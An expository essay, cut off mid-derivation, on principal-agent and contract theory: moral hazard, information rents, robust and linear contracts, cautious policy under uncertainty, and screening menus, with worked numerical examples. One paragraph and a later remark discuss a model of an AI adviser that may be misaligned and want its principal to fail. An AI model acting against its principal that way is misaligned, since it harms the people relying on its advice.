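# Instructing an Agent You Know Imperfectly: Principal-Agent Theory, Robust Contracts and AI Systems

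## Principals, agents and what a principal may not know

Principal-agent theory is the part of economics that studies delegation. A principal wants a task done, and an agent carries it out and chooses how. For example, a manager runs a company for its shareholders, and a builder puts up a house for its owner. The principal and agent share some interests but not all, and the agent knows things that the principal does not. Economists built the basic models in the 1970s. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (Novikov, 2026) traces this history alongside a parallel Soviet tradition. Computer scientists later took up the subject, partly because people now delegate work to AI systems. *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) gives the example of a brand that gets its marketing content from an AI agent. Providers usually charge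 for AI by subscription or by the token (a fragment of text), but the brand could instead pay according to the profit or the audience that the campaign brings in.

An instruction is anything the principal commits to in order to steer the agent. It may be a contract (a schedule of payments that depend on observed results), a permitted set (the actions among which the agent may choose freely), or a written directive. The agent's response function gives its action under each possible instruction. A principal who knew this function would only have to look up what the agent does under each instruction and choose the one with the best result. Real principals know only part of the function, and what they should do depends greatly on which part is missing.

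### Hidden actions and hidden types

*Moral hazard and observability* (Holmstrom, 1979) set out what became the standard model of a hidden action. The agent chooses a level of effort that the principal cannot see. Effort and luck together produce a result that both can see, so payment can depend only on the result. Economists call the resulting conflict moral hazard. In one of Holmstrom's examples, a repairman's effort determines how long, on average, a machine runs before it breaks down. A long run suggests careful work but doesn't prove it. An owner who could watch the repair would pay a flat wage for the right effort, which would suit a repairman who dislikes risk. An owner who cannot watch has to make pay rise with running time, which exposes the repairman to risk he would rather avoid. In Holmstrom's numerical version, effort is 1 when the owner can watch and 1/2 when the owner cannot,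 and a weighted sum of the two parties' welfare falls from 3/4 to 9/16.

An agent's hidden type is the set of private characteristics, such as its cost of effort, that it knows before the work starts. Suppose a contractor knows whether a drain will cost it 60 or 100 to lay, and the householder does not. A price of 100 gets the drain laid in either case, but leaves the contractor a profit of 40 if its cost is 60. That profit is an information rent, which the principal must leave to the agent because only the agent knows its type. Principals can sometimes shrink the rent by letting the agent choose from a menu of contracts, because the choice reveals something about its type.

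An instruction is incentive compatible if the intended action is the agent's own best choice under it. According to Novikov, the economist Leonid Hurwicz introduced the concept in papers of 1972 and 1973. A commission may give a salesperson a reason to stay late to close a sale even when nobody is checking, which a flat salary does not. A participation condition requires that the agent expect at least as much from the deal as from its best alternative, since otherwise it will turn the work down. Limited liability means that payments to the agent can never fall below a fixed minimum, usually zero. For example, an employer may withhold a bonus after a bad quarter but cannot make the employee pay for the losses.

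### An agent the principal knows completely

Dütting and colleagues work through an example small enough to solve by hand. The agent has three actions, and the result is worth 0, 1 or 7 to the principal. The table gives the probability of each result under each action.

| | Result worth 0 | Result worth 1 | Result worth 7 | Cost to the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Action 2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
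| Action 3 | 0 | 1/6 | 5/6 | 2 |

The principal knows every number here but cannot see which action the agent takes. Both parties care only about expected money. The three actions bring in 0, 4 and 6 on average, or 0, 3 and 4 after subtracting the agent's cost, so action 3 creates the most value. A principal who could see the action would pay 2 for action 3, just covering the agent's cost, and keep 4.

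A contract in this setting is a list of three payments (t₁, t₂, t₃), one for each result and none below zero. The search for the best one looks awkward, because the agent's own choice sits inside the principal's problem. Most earlier analyses replaced that choice with a simpler condition, that no small change of effort should benefit the agent. James Mirrlees showed that the shortcut is generally invalid: an agent that gains nothing from small changes may still gain from a large one. Hart and Grossman (1983), in *An Analysis of the Principal-Agent Problem*, took another route. Fix one action, find the cheapest contract under which the agent prefers it, do the same for every other action, and compare. For each fixed action the search is a convex program, a type of optimization problem in which any local optimum is a global one. When neither party minds risk it becomes a linear program, which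 computers solve quickly. With qᵢⱼ for the probability of result j under action i, and cᵢ for the action's cost, the program for action i is:

minimize Σⱼ qᵢⱼtⱼ, subject to Σⱼ qᵢⱼtⱼ − cᵢ ≥ Σⱼ qₖⱼtⱼ − cₖ for every other action k, and tⱼ ≥ 0 for every j.

Action 1 needs no payment and brings the principal nothing. For action 2 the agent must expect at least 1, to cover its cost. The contract (0, 0, 2) does that exactly, and the principal keeps 4 − 1 = 3. For action 3 the binding comparison is with action 2:

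t₂/6 + 5t₃/6 − 2 ≥ t₂/2 + t₃/2 − 1, which simplifies to t₃ ≥ t₂ + 3.

The cheapest payments that satisfy it are t₂ = 0 and t₃ = 3. The agent then expects to be paid 2.5, which leaves it 0.5 after its cost, and the principal keeps 6 − 2.5 = 3.5. So the best contract is (0, 0, 3).

The contract pays nothing for the result worth 1, even though the principal values it, because that result is three times as likely under action 2 as under action 3, so paying for it would encourage the wrong action. Carroll (2018), in *Robustness in Mechanism Design and Contracting*, concludes more generally that the optimal contract rewards evidence that the agent did the right thing, and that a good result matters only so far as it provides such evidence. He also points out that real performance contracts do not look like this, since they do not include likelihood ratios.

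The agent gets 0.5 because of limited liability. Without that condition, the principal could charge the agent a fee of 4 and let it keep whatever the project earned, which is the contract (−4, −3, 3). The agent would still take action 3 but net zero, and the principal would get the full 4. Some actions, however, cannot be induced by any contract. Dütting and colleagues cite a 1991 result by Hermalin and Katz that this happens if some random mixture of the other actions produces the same results with the same probabilities at a lower average cost. The agent would always prefer the mixture, because it would bring the same expected pay at a lower cost, and the principal could not detect the difference from the results.

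A linear contract pays the agent a fixed share of output. With a share α, the agent nets 4α − 1 from action 2 and 6α − 2 from action 3, so it switches from idleness to action 2 at a share of 1/4 and to action 3 at a share of 1/2. The principal keeps three quarters of 4 at the lower share and half of 6 at the higher one, which is 3 in both cases, and no other share does better. This is 0.5, or about 14 percent, less than the principal would earn from the best contract of any form. However, Carroll (2015) proved in *Robustness and Linear Contracts* that linear contracts are best against an agent whose other actions are unknown.

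### How little it takes to break the tuned contract

Under (0, 0, 3) the agent nets 0.5 from either action 2 or action 3, so the principal gets 3.5 only if an indifferent agent chooses what suits the principal. Novikov's tradition calls this assumption the benevolence hypothesis. It also has a rival convention, which assumes the agent picks whichever of its equally good choices is worst for the principal. If the table is right, the choice of convention matters little, since raising the last payment from 3 to 3.01 breaks the tie.

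Now suppose action 3 costs the agent 2.1 instead of 2. The agent nets 0.4 from action 3 and 0.5 from action 2, so it switches to action 2. The principal then collects 4 on average, pays out 1.5 and keeps 2.5. A 5 percent error in one cost has reduced the principal's payoff by 29 percent. A principal who knew the true cost would offer (0, 0, 3.3) and keep 3.25, so the higher cost accounts for 0.25 of the loss and the principal's ignorance of it for the other 0.75.

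The response function explains why. Consider only contracts that pay an amount t for the result worth 7 and nothing otherwise. With the original costs, the agent idles while t is below 2, takes action 2 while t is at least 2 but below 3, and takes action 3 once t reaches 3. The principal's payoff falls from 3 towards 2.5 as t rises from 2 towards 3, jumps to 3.5 at t = 3, and then falls again. The best offer is therefore exactly at the jump. The principal loses 0.25 by offering 0.3 too much, but almost 1 by offering 0.01 too little. Bernasconi, Castiglioni and Marchesi (2024) observe more generally in *Regret-Minimizing Contracts* that the agent's best response "changes abruptly" with its costs. The principal's payoff can also jump under a linear contract. At a share of exactly 1/2, the rise in cost to 2.1 reduces it from 3 to 2.

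A small mistake about an agent's hidden type can also cause a large loss. Carroll's survey describes a seller who thinks a buyer's value for a good is 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability. The best price is 2, which earns 4/3 on average. If the middle buyer values the good at slightly less than 2, that buyer won't pay the price, and the average falls to 2/3.

An agent that reasons slightly badly does similar damage. *Contract Design Under Approximate Best Responses* (Bacchiocchi, Gan and colleagues, 2025) lets the agent take any action that falls short of its best by less than δ, and assumes it takes the one that is worst for the principal. Under (0, 0, 3), any δ above zero allows action 2.

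A general repair that needs very little information is to add to the tuned contract p a fraction α of the principal's profit in each outcome, so that the payments become p + α(r − p), where r lists the rewards. The intended action was already the agent's best under p. Under the new contract, the agent also loses α for every unit by which another action lowers that profit, so an agent that tolerates a loss of at most δ will not lower it by more than δ/α. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the added payment costs the principal at most α. The principal's total loss is therefore at most about δ/α + α, and this bound is smallest at α = √δ, where it equals 2√δ. Bacchiocchi and colleagues prove a slightly tighter bound, 2√δ − δ, and show that the loss in some problems comes arbitrarily close to it. Carroll and Meng (2016), in *Locally robust contracts for moral hazard*, study a principal who is slightly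 wrong about how actions turn into output, and find that refunding a small fraction of profit is essentially the best correction that does not depend on the details of the case.

In the example, a refund of one tenth turns (0, 0, 3) into (0, 0.1, 3.4). The principal then keeps 3.15 whether action 3 costs 2 or 2.1, though at 2.1 the agent is again indifferent. That is much better than 2.5 and slightly worse than the 3.25 from (0, 0, 3.3), but choosing (0, 0, 3.3) requires knowing where the error lies. The general bound is less reassuring, because with rewards scaled to a maximum of 1 and δ at 0.01, the principal may still lose as much as 0.19.

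### What the principal may not know

Each kind of ignorance concerns something that the table above takes for granted. In the mildest case, the principal knows that a larger bonus brings more effort, but not how much more. The principal may also be unsure of the agent's costs and know only a set in which they lie, as in the work of Bernasconi and colleagues. Or the table may omit some of the agent's possible actions. For example, if a fourth action produces the result worth 7 for a month and nothing afterwards, the agent will take it if the contract makes it the most profitable choice.

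The table also assumes that the agent cares only about payment minus cost, but a doctor, for example, may like ordering scans. When the principal doesn't know such preferences, or can't offset them with payments, the natural tool is a permitted set of actions. The principal also may not know what the agent believes or how it reasons. An agent that wrongly believes action 3 succeeds only half the time will not choose it under (0, 0, 3), even if the principal's arithmetic is correct. Finally, the agent may be an organization with its own internal structure, a possibility that Walton and Carroll (2022) study in *A General Framework for Robust Contracting Models*.

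Not knowing whether an agent is loyal is a different kind of problem from not knowing its costs. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) considers an AI adviser that is either aligned, so that it shares the principal's objective, or misaligned, which in this model means that it wants the principal to do badly. The refund that corrects for a small mistake about costs doesn't work on a misaligned adviser, because such an adviser has no interest in a share of the profit.

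### Choosing an instruction without knowing the response

When the principal allows for several possible agents, "the best contract" no longer has a single meaning. Suppose that action 3 costs the agent either 1.8 or 3, and the other numbers stay the same. The table gives the principal's payoff from two contracts, assuming the agent breaks ties in the principal's favor.

| Contract | If action 3 costs 1.8 | If action 3 costs 3 |
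|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 2) | 3 | 3 |
| (0, 0, 2.4) | 4 | 2.8 |
| Best contract for a principal who knows the cost | 4 | 3 |

A principal with a prior assigns a probability to each possibility and maximizes the average payoff. Here the contract (0, 0, 2.4) is the best choice if the probability of the lower cost is above 1/6. This method uses everything the principal believes, but it assumes that the principal can assign these probabilities and has reason to trust them. A contract based on a wrong prior can fail just as (0, 0, 3) failed.

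The worst-case criterion judges an instruction by its guarantee, which is its lowest expected payoff over all agents considered possible. It selects (0, 0, 2), which guarantees 3 against 2.8. The criterion uses no probabilities, but the principal must still decide which agents are possible, and the answer can depend on that decision. Carroll's survey notes that without any restriction nothing can be guaranteed, since the agent might be unable to do anything. Carroll answers the complaint that nobody plans for the worst case alone by replying that hardly anybody has a complete prior either. He suggests reading a guarantee as a property of the contract that is worth knowing whatever the principal's psychology. That seems right for explaining why a form of contract is common, but a principal who is about to sign one will care more about whether the worst case is at all likely.

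For a single round, Bernasconi and colleagues define regret as the largest gap, over all possible costs, between a fully informed principal's payoff and the actual payoff. The contract (0, 0, 2) has a regret of 1, because the principal forgoes that much when the cost is low, while (0, 0, 2.4) has a regret of only 0.2. The second contract is therefore better by regret, although the first is better by the worst-case criterion. Regret can also help to choose between options when no useful guarantee is possible. A seller who knows only that a buyer's value lies between 0 and 1 cannot guarantee any revenue, since the value may be 0, but some ways of pricing still have less regret than others. Using regret assumes that the informed principal's payoff is the right benchmark. A small regret is also useful because the expected shortfall is no larger than the regret under any prior over the same possibilities.

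Over many rounds, regret instead means the total shortfall from the best single instruction chosen with hindsight, and the principal keeps it low by learning. This makes sense only if later agents resemble earlier ones.

Hurwicz, who gave economists the term "incentive compatibility", had proposed a compromise in 1951. His criterion scores each option by a weighted average of its best and worst cases. With a weight w on the best case, (0, 0, 2.4) scores 2.8 + 1.2w and (0, 0, 2) scores 3, so the first wins when w exceeds 1/6. When there are only two possibilities, w works like the prior probability of the better one. This is no longer true if there is a third possibility, that action 3 costs 2. The contract (0, 0, 2.4) then yields 2.8, which is already its worst case, so its score stays the same however likely the new possibility is. With w at 1/2, it still scores 3.4 and beats the safe contract's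 3. But a principal who gives the new possibility a probability of 90 percent, and each of the others 5 percent, expects only 2.86 from it and should prefer the safe contract.

*Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) explains how ignoring the payoffs between the best and the worst follows from assumptions that look harmless. Suppose that it doesn't matter which state of the world has which payoff, or whether a state is split in two when each option has the same payoff in both halves. Compare the payoffs (0, 0, 1) with (1, 1, 0) across three states. Merging the first two states leaves (0, 1) and (1, 0), which differ only in how the states are labelled, so the two options are equally good. But (1, 1, 0) is a relabelling of (0, 1, 1), so (0, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1) are equally good, and everything between them must be too. Anyone who thinks that (0,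 1, 1) is plainly better, because its payoff is higher in one state and the same in the others, has to give up one of the assumptions.

Fudenberg and Liang have a more concrete reason to look at the two extremes. Their adviser is either fully aligned with the principal or fully opposed, so the weight on the worst case can naturally be read as the probability that the AI is misaligned. This reading is not exact, because the best case also assumes the most favourable possible facts, and the worst case assumes the least favourable.

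## Instructions when the agent's response has known probabilities

A principal with a prior chooses the instruction with the highest average payoff. This rule can lead the principal to deliberately aim for less than it wants.

### Asking for less than the target

Suppose a factory manager needs exactly 10 extra tonnes of output this week and offers the crew a bonus of x to get it. Each unit of bonus brings a tonnes, so the result is ax. The manager knows from similar crews that a has mean m and variance v, but doesn't know its value for this crew. Missing the target T in either direction costs the manager the square of the miss, and the bonus itself is too small to matter. The expected loss is then

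E[(ax − T)²] = (mx − T)² + vx².

The first term is the square of the average miss, and the second is the variance of the result, which grows with the bonus. Setting the derivative 2m(mx − T) + 2vx to zero gives the best bonus:

x = mT/(m² + v).

With m = 1, v = 0.25 and T = 10, a bonus of 10 would hit the target on average, but the best bonus is 8. The expected loss is 0 + 25 = 25 at a bonus of 10 and 4 + 16 = 20 at a bonus of 8. The manager accepts an average shortfall of 2 tonnes because the smaller bonus makes the result less variable.

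Brainard (1967), in *Uncertainty and the effectiveness of policy*, obtained this result for a government that can only estimate how the economy will respond to its policies. Martin (1999), in *Caution and gradualism in monetary policy under uncertainty*, multiplies the policy that would be right without uncertainty by 1/(1 + k²), where k is the standard deviation of the response divided by its mean. In the factory example, k is 1/2, so the fraction is 0.8. Central bankers still refer to the idea. A speech published by the Federal Reserve (2024) describes it as a two-step procedure in which the policymaker first finds the best policy without uncertainty and then adjusts it.

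*Policymaking under uncertainty* (Barlevy, 2009) explains that caution helps only because a stronger instruction makes the result more variable than a weaker one does. If machines break down at random, the result varies more, but equally under every bonus, so the best bonus stays the same. "Ask for less" therefore means "stay closer to the instruction whose effect you know best". In the formula, that instruction is a bonus of zero. But suppose the crew has long worked for a bonus of 15, so the manager knows its effect best, and it now brings 5 tonnes too many. The cautious manager cuts the bonus by 4 instead of 5, and so pays more than a manager who ignored the uncertainty.

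Brainard also found that a policymaker with one target should generally use every available instrument. If the manager can divide the work between two crews whose responses are independent and equally uncertain, the best bonus is about 4.4 for each. The expected loss falls from 20 to 11.1 because the crews' unexpected responses partly cancel out. This also lets the manager aim closer to the target, with a total bonus of 8.9.

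### When a stronger instruction is better

Caution can be wrong when the agent's response is correlated with other shocks. Let the result be ax + u, where u is a shock with mean zero and covariance c with a. The expected loss gains a term 2cx, and the best bonus becomes (mT − c)/(m² + v). In the factory, this is above 10 whenever c is below −2.5. If u has a standard deviation of 8 and a correlation of −0.75 with a, then c = −3 and the best bonus is 10.4. The expected loss is then 28.8, compared with 36 at the cautious bonus of 8. The larger bonus helps because it tends to raise output most in the weeks when output would otherwise be low.

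Martin describes the same effect in monetary policy. If interest rates have the most effect when inflation would otherwise persist, a central bank should respond more strongly than it would without uncertainty. This depends on the economy. Martin cites studies of the United States and Britain that found little or no evidence for a stronger response, and one of Australia that supported it.

Persistence can matter even without such a correlation. According to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *The Implications of Uncertainty for Monetary Policy* (1999), caution is best if the main uncertainty is about how well policy works, but a more aggressive policy may be best if the main uncertainty is about how long a disturbance lasts. Delay is one way this can happen. Suppose a backlog of 10 tonnes will either shrink by half every week or grow by half every week, with equal probability, and a bonus takes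 two weeks to have any effect. The average growth factor is 1, which suggests planning for 10 tonnes, but after two weeks the backlog will be either 2.5 or 22.5 tonnes, an average of 12.5.

The best bonus also depends on the squared loss, which penalizes a shortfall and an equal excess by the same amount. Suppose a is either 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability, which keeps the mean at 1 and the variance at 0.25. If the loss from a shortfall is three times the loss from an equal excess, the best bonus rises from 8 to 10, and it rises further if that multiple is larger.

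A principal who can learn from the result has another reason to ask for more. Suppose a still has two possible values, and chance adds between −5 and 5 tonnes, with every amount in that range equally likely. The manager needs another 10 tonnes next week and will see this week's result first. After a bonus of 8, a result between 7 and 9 tonnes fits both values of a, so there is a 20 percent chance that the manager learns nothing. After a bonus of 10, the result always shows which value is right. Over the two weeks, the best first bonus is 8.8, more than caution alone would suggest but still less than 10. If the second order mattered three times as much as the first, the best first bonus would be 10.

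Considering only the worst case, without a prior, can make a principal act either more boldly or more timidly, as Barlevy (2010) shows in *Robustness and Macroeconomic Policy*. Early studies of worst-case monetary policy mostly recommended strong responses because of the particular models they used. In the factory example, the best bonus depends on the range of possible values of a. If the manager knows only that a lies between 0.5 and 1.5, a bonus of 10 gives the smallest worst-case loss. If a could be negative, so that a bonus might reduce output, the best worst-case bonus is 0.

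### Naming a price or ordering a quantity

Unlike the factory crew, which has no useful private knowledge, a supplier usually knows its own costs better than its customer does. The customer can decide how far to let the supplier act on that knowledge. *Prices vs. Quantities* (Weitzman, 1974) compares two simple instructions. The principal can order a fixed quantity, or name a price per unit and let the agent choose the quantity. Weitzman's principal is a planner who wants to maximize total benefit minus cost and doesn't mind how much money changes hands. If the planner knew the costs, the two instructions would do equally well, because for any quantity the planner could find a price that leads the agent to produce it.

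Let q̂ be the best fixed order. Near q̂, the marginal cost (the cost of one more unit) is C′ + α + C″(q − q̂), where α is a cost shock with mean zero and variance σ² that only the agent sees. The marginal benefit is B′ + B″(q − q̂), where B″ is negative because each extra unit is worth less than the last. At q̂, the expected marginal cost equals the marginal benefit, so B′ = C′.

The best price is C′. The agent produces until its marginal cost equals the price, so its quantity differs from q̂ by d = −α/C″. Compared with the fixed order, this changes benefit minus cost by −αd + (B″ − C″)d²/2. Substituting for d gives α²(B″ + C″)/(2C″²), and averaging over α gives the advantage of a price:

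Δ = σ²(B″ + C″)/(2C″²).

The sign depends on which slope is steeper. For example, suppose the best fixed order is 10 units, where marginal benefit and expected marginal cost are both 20. Marginal cost rises by 2 per unit and is equally likely to be 2 higher or 2 lower than expected, so σ² = 4.

| | Marginal benefit falls by 1 per unit | Marginal benefit falls by 3 per unit |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal quantity if cost is high, low | 9.33, 10.67 | 9.6, 10.4 |
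| Quantity under a price of 20 | 9, 11 | 9, 11 |
| Quantity under a fixed order | 10, 10 | 10, 10 |
| Advantage of the price | 0.5 | −0.5 |

An agent given a price adjusts in the right direction but goes too far, because it ignores the falling value of extra units. An agent given a fixed order doesn't adjust at all. The overreaction does less harm than the fixed order when the value of extra units falls very slowly, and more harm when it falls steeply.

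A price does especially badly when marginal cost is nearly flat. If marginal cost rises by only 0.5 per unit, the same shock moves the agent's quantity by 4 units in either direction. With the flatter benefit, the advantage of the price then falls from 0.5 to −4. Weitzman concludes that prices can be a disastrous choice far more often than quantities can. One of his examples is an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of flights, where too few would be disastrous and extra ones useless. Another is a specialized ball bearing, since a shortage leaves machines and materials idle along the production line. Weitzman also notes that companies almost never direct their own divisions by setting internal prices, though he grants that companies may exist to handle the cases where prices work badly.

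Uncertainty about the benefit affects the comparison only if it is correlated with the cost. During an epidemic, for example, nursing hours cost more and are also worth more, so a hospital that pays a fixed price will get fewer hours when it needs them most. In general, a covariance of s between the benefit and cost shocks lowers the advantage of a price by s/C″, so a covariance of 1 would cancel the advantage of 0.5 in the table.

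Weitzman also considers a planner who is unsure how strongly the agent responds to a price, the kind of uncertainty Brainard studied. This uncertainty makes the fixed order more attractive relative to a price. If the response has a standard deviation of half its mean, as in the factory example, the price's advantage over the fixed order falls from 0.5 to 0.375.

Having several agents favors a price. Suppose two suppliers with independent costs share the work, each with a cost curve such that their combined costs match the single supplier's. The price now does better by 0.25 in the column where it did worse by 0.5. Under a price, the supplier whose costs turn out lower produces more, and the total varies less because the shocks partly cancel.

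The planner could do better than either instruction by paying the agent the full benefit of whatever it produced, because the agent would then choose the ideal quantity every time. In the table, this would be better than the fixed order by 0.67 with the flatter benefit and 0.4 with the steeper one. Weitzman leaves such schedules aside because he wants to compare two simple, common instructions. An ordinary buyer would also object that the agent would keep the whole benefit. The buyer could charge a fee in return, but to set it, the buyer would need to know the agent's expected profit, which depends on the agent's cost.

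### A menu for an agent with a private cost

Suppose q units are worth 10q − q²/2 to a buyer. The buyer wants to maximize this value minus the payment to the supplier. The supplier's cost per unit is 2 or 4 with equal probability, and only the supplier knows which. The buyer can count the units, so hidden effort is not a problem here.

A buyer who knew the supplier's unit cost would order until the value of one more unit, 10 − q, fell to that cost. The buyer would order 8 units from a low-cost supplier and 6 from a high-cost one. Paying only the cost, the buyer would keep 48 − 16 = 32 with the low-cost supplier and 42 − 24 = 18 with the high-cost one, an average of 25.

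A buyer who doesn't know the supplier's cost can't rely on those two deals, because a low-cost supplier could claim to have high costs, deliver 6 units for 24, and make a profit of 12. To get 8 units from that supplier, the buyer has to offer the same profit, which means paying 28 instead of 16. The buyer then keeps 20 with a low-cost supplier and 18 with a high-cost one, or 19 on average.

The buyer can do better by ordering less from the high-cost supplier. If that order is h units at a payment of 4h, a low-cost supplier that takes it earns an information rent of 2h, which the larger order has to match. With l units ordered from the low-cost supplier, the buyer's average payoff is

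½[10l − l²/2 − 2l − 2h] + ½[10h − h²/2 − 4h].

The best l is still 8. For h, the derivative is zero when 10 − h − 4 − 2 = 0, so h = 4.

| Supplier | Units | Payment | Supplier's profit | Buyer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit cost 2 | 8 | 24 | 8 | 24 |
| Unit cost 4 | 4 | 16 | 0 | 16 |

The buyer now gets 20 on average. Cutting the smaller order from 6 units to 4 loses the buyer 2 if the supplier's cost is high but saves 4 in rent if it is low. The low-cost supplier makes 8 from either deal and, as these models usually assume, takes the one the buyer prefers. The high-cost supplier won't take the larger order, because delivering it would cost 32. Economists call this screening, since the supplier's choice from the menu reveals its cost. With a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, the buyer could get at most 18, by ordering 6 units for 24.

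The menu works only if the buyer can commit to it. Once the supplier has chosen the smaller order, the buyer knows the cost is 4 and would like to buy two more units at that price, which would bring its payoff in that case back to 18. But a low-cost supplier that expected this would also choose the smaller order, to earn another 4 on the extra units. To prevent that, the buyer would have to leave the low-cost supplier a rent of 12, which would bring the average payoff back to 19.

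The best menu also depends on the prior. If p is the probability of the low cost, the best smaller order is 6 − 2p/(1 − p). This falls to zero at p = 3/4, and above that the buyer should deal only with low-cost suppliers. But an error in the prior may not reduce the buyer's payoff much. If the true probability of the low cost is 20 percent instead of 50, the buyer earns 17.6 on average with the menu in the table and would earn 18.5 with the best menu. Errors about the costs can reduce the payoff much more. If the higher cost is 4.1 instead of 4, the high-cost supplier refuses to deal, and the average payoff falls from 20 to 12. If the lower cost is 2.1 instead of 2, the low-cost supplier switches to the smaller order, and the buyer gets 16 whatever the cost. So the buyer should probably worry more about getting the possible costs right than about their probabilities, and should leave each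 type of supplier a little more profit than the calculation requires.

### When effort is hidden as well

Often the principal can see neither the agent's type nor its effort. Guruganesh, Schneider and Wang (2020), in *Contracts under Moral Hazard and Adverse Selection*, give the example of a health insurer that offers several policies. People with and without existing illnesses choose among the policies, and each policy affects how much its holders exercise or go for check-ups. The agent can both take a contract meant for another type and choose an action that the contract wasn't meant to encourage.

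The earlier example of an agent with three actions shows why this matters. Action 2 costs the agent 1 and brings in 4 on average, while action 3 brings in 6 and costs either 1.8 or 3, as before, but now with equal probability.

If the principal can see the action but doesn't know the cost, it can offer 1 for action 2 and 1.8 for action 3. The low-cost agent takes action 3 and the high-cost agent takes action 2. Neither earns a rent, because action 2 costs both agents the same and 1.8 would not cover the high-cost agent's cost of action 3. If instead the principal knows the cost but can't see the action, the best contract is (0, 0, 2.4) for the low-cost agent and (0, 0, 2) for the high-cost agent.

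If the principal knows neither and offers those two contracts as a menu, the high-cost agent will choose (0, 0, 2.4) and take action 2, which earns it 0.2 instead of nothing. No change to the menu solves this problem. Any contract that gets the low-cost agent to take action 3 must pay at least 2.4 more for the best result than for the middle one, so it gives the high-cost agent at least 0.2 for taking action 2. The menu is therefore no better than offering (0, 0, 2.4) to everyone.

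| What the principal knows | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| Cost and action | 3.6 |
| Action only | 3.6 |
| Cost only | 3.5 |
| Neither | 3.4 |

The principal loses nothing here by not knowing the cost if it can see the action, but loses 0.1 if the action is hidden. Guruganesh and his coauthors cite Gottlieb and Moreira (2015), who identify general conditions under which the best menu is a single contract.

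In other problems, a menu can earn much more than a single contract. *The Power of Menus in Contract Design* (Guruganesh, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) gives examples with only three types in which the best menu outearns the best single contract by a factor that grows in proportion to the number of actions. With only two actions, the factor can still grow with the logarithm of the number of types. These examples are built to be extreme, so they don't indicate how much an ordinary employer would gain from a menu.

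### Why the best menu is hard to compute

When there are several types, the principal has to decide which action each type should take. This requires a linear program for each possible assignment of actions to types, rather than one for each action. Each program finds the cheapest menu that gets every type to take its assigned action. With three actions, there are 9 assignments for two types, 59,049 for ten types and about 3.5 billion for twenty.

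Guruganesh, Schneider and Wang proved that the problem is NP-hard, so a fast algorithm for it would also give a fast algorithm for every problem whose solutions are easy to check. Nobody has found one. Even getting within a certain fixed percentage of the best profit is NP-hard. The same is true of finding the best single contract, and both problems are hard even with only five actions. However, the computation remains manageable if the number of types is small and fixed.

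*Contracts with Private Cost per Unit-of-Effort* (Alon, Dütting and Talgam-Cohen, 2021) studies an agent whose type is a single number, its cost per unit of effort. Having only one private number does not make the problem easy. *Matching Tasks to Agents* (2026) describes a 2025 result by Castiglioni and colleagues, who found an efficient way to turn problems with many private characteristics into problems with one, while almost preserving the quality of approximate solutions. The same paper also cites an efficient method for the one-number case that comes within any chosen fixed amount of the best profit, which may be enough for a principal whose payoff is large compared with that amount.

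More complicated menus can be easier to compute. In a randomized menu, each item is a lottery over contracts. The agent chooses a lottery, sees which contract it has drawn, and then decides what to do. A lottery between two ordinary contracts leaves the agent's response to each of them unchanged, whereas averaging their payments may give a contract under which the agent does something quite different. This makes lotteries much easier to optimize over, and efficient algorithms can find randomized menus whose profit is as close as desired to the highest possible.

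Lotteries also make menus of linear contracts useful. Every agent would take the largest share from an ordinary menu, but agents of different types may prefer different lotteries over shares. Guruganesh and colleagues found problems in which the best lottery sometimes gives the agent more than the whole output, so the principal is certain to lose money on that draw. Few employers seem likely to offer such a contract, even if it raises their average profit.

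A single linear contract is easy to compute and explain, but it may earn much less than a menu. Guruganesh, Schneider and Wang prove that with n actions and T equally common types of agent that have the same costs, the best linear contract earns at least a fraction of order 1/(n log T) of the total value the work could create. In some problems it earns no more than that. But if each type can only work or not work, the best linear contract earns at least a fixed fraction of what the best randomized menu of linear contracts would earn, regardless of the number of types. The advantage of a menu also depends on having a prior, which the principal may have to learn from experience. If the principal doesn't know all of the agent's possible actions and cares only about the guarantee, a menu does no better than the best single contract.

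## Sharing output when some of the agent's actions are unknown

A principal who sets a tuned bonus or a menu needs a complete list of what the agent might do. *Simple versus Optimal Contracts* (Dütting, Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen, 2018) describes a job for which the calculated best contract pays about 3.93 for a result worth 5, 2.04 for a result worth 5.1, and nothing for a result worth 5.2. A salesperson with sales of 5.2 would earn more under that contract by cancelling an order to bring the total down to 5. The calculation left this out because cancelling orders was not on the list of actions.

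People can hardly assign probabilities to actions they have not thought of. Carroll therefore looked for the contract that gives the principal the best guarantee when the principal knows some of the agent's actions and any others may exist. He found that this contract is linear.

In Carroll's model, an action is a probability distribution over output y, together with a nonnegative cost c to the agent. The principal sees only the output, whose lowest possible value is 0, and commits to a nonnegative payment w(y) for each output level. The agent knows all its own actions and, as before, maximizes its expected payment minus cost and breaks ties in the principal's favor. At least one action known to the principal must have an expected output greater than its cost.

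Suppose the principal knows of one productive action, which brings in 100 on average and costs the agent 25. The agent can also do nothing. If the principal were sure that the agent had no other actions, it could offer a share of 1/4, which just covers the agent's cost, and keep the whole surplus of 75. But the agent may also be able to do the job badly, at no cost, and produce 5. It would net 1.25 from the bad job and nothing from the good one, so it would choose the bad job and leave the principal with 3.75. A free action that produced even less could leave the principal with almost nothing, so a share of 1/4 guarantees the principal nothing.

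### What a share of output guarantees

A larger share does better. Let the share be α, and let U be the most that the agent can expect to net from a known action, which is 100α − 25 in the example. The following holds for whatever action the agent actually takes:

1. The agent's expected payment is at least its expected payment minus cost, because costs cannot be negative.
2. Its expected payment minus cost is at least U, because it could have taken the known action instead.
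3. The principal keeps (1 − α)y and pays αy, so it always keeps (1 − α)/α times what it pays.
4. The principal therefore expects to keep at least U(1 − α)/α.

With a share of 1/2, U is 25 and the principal keeps as much as it pays the agent, so the guarantee is 25. The principal cannot count on more, because the agent may have a free action that produces slightly more than 50 on average. The agent would net slightly more than 25 from that action and prefer it to the known one, which would leave the principal with barely more than 25.

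To find the best share for a known action with expected output E[y] and cost c, write the guarantee as

(1 − α)(E[y] − c/α) = E[y] + c − αE[y] − c/α.

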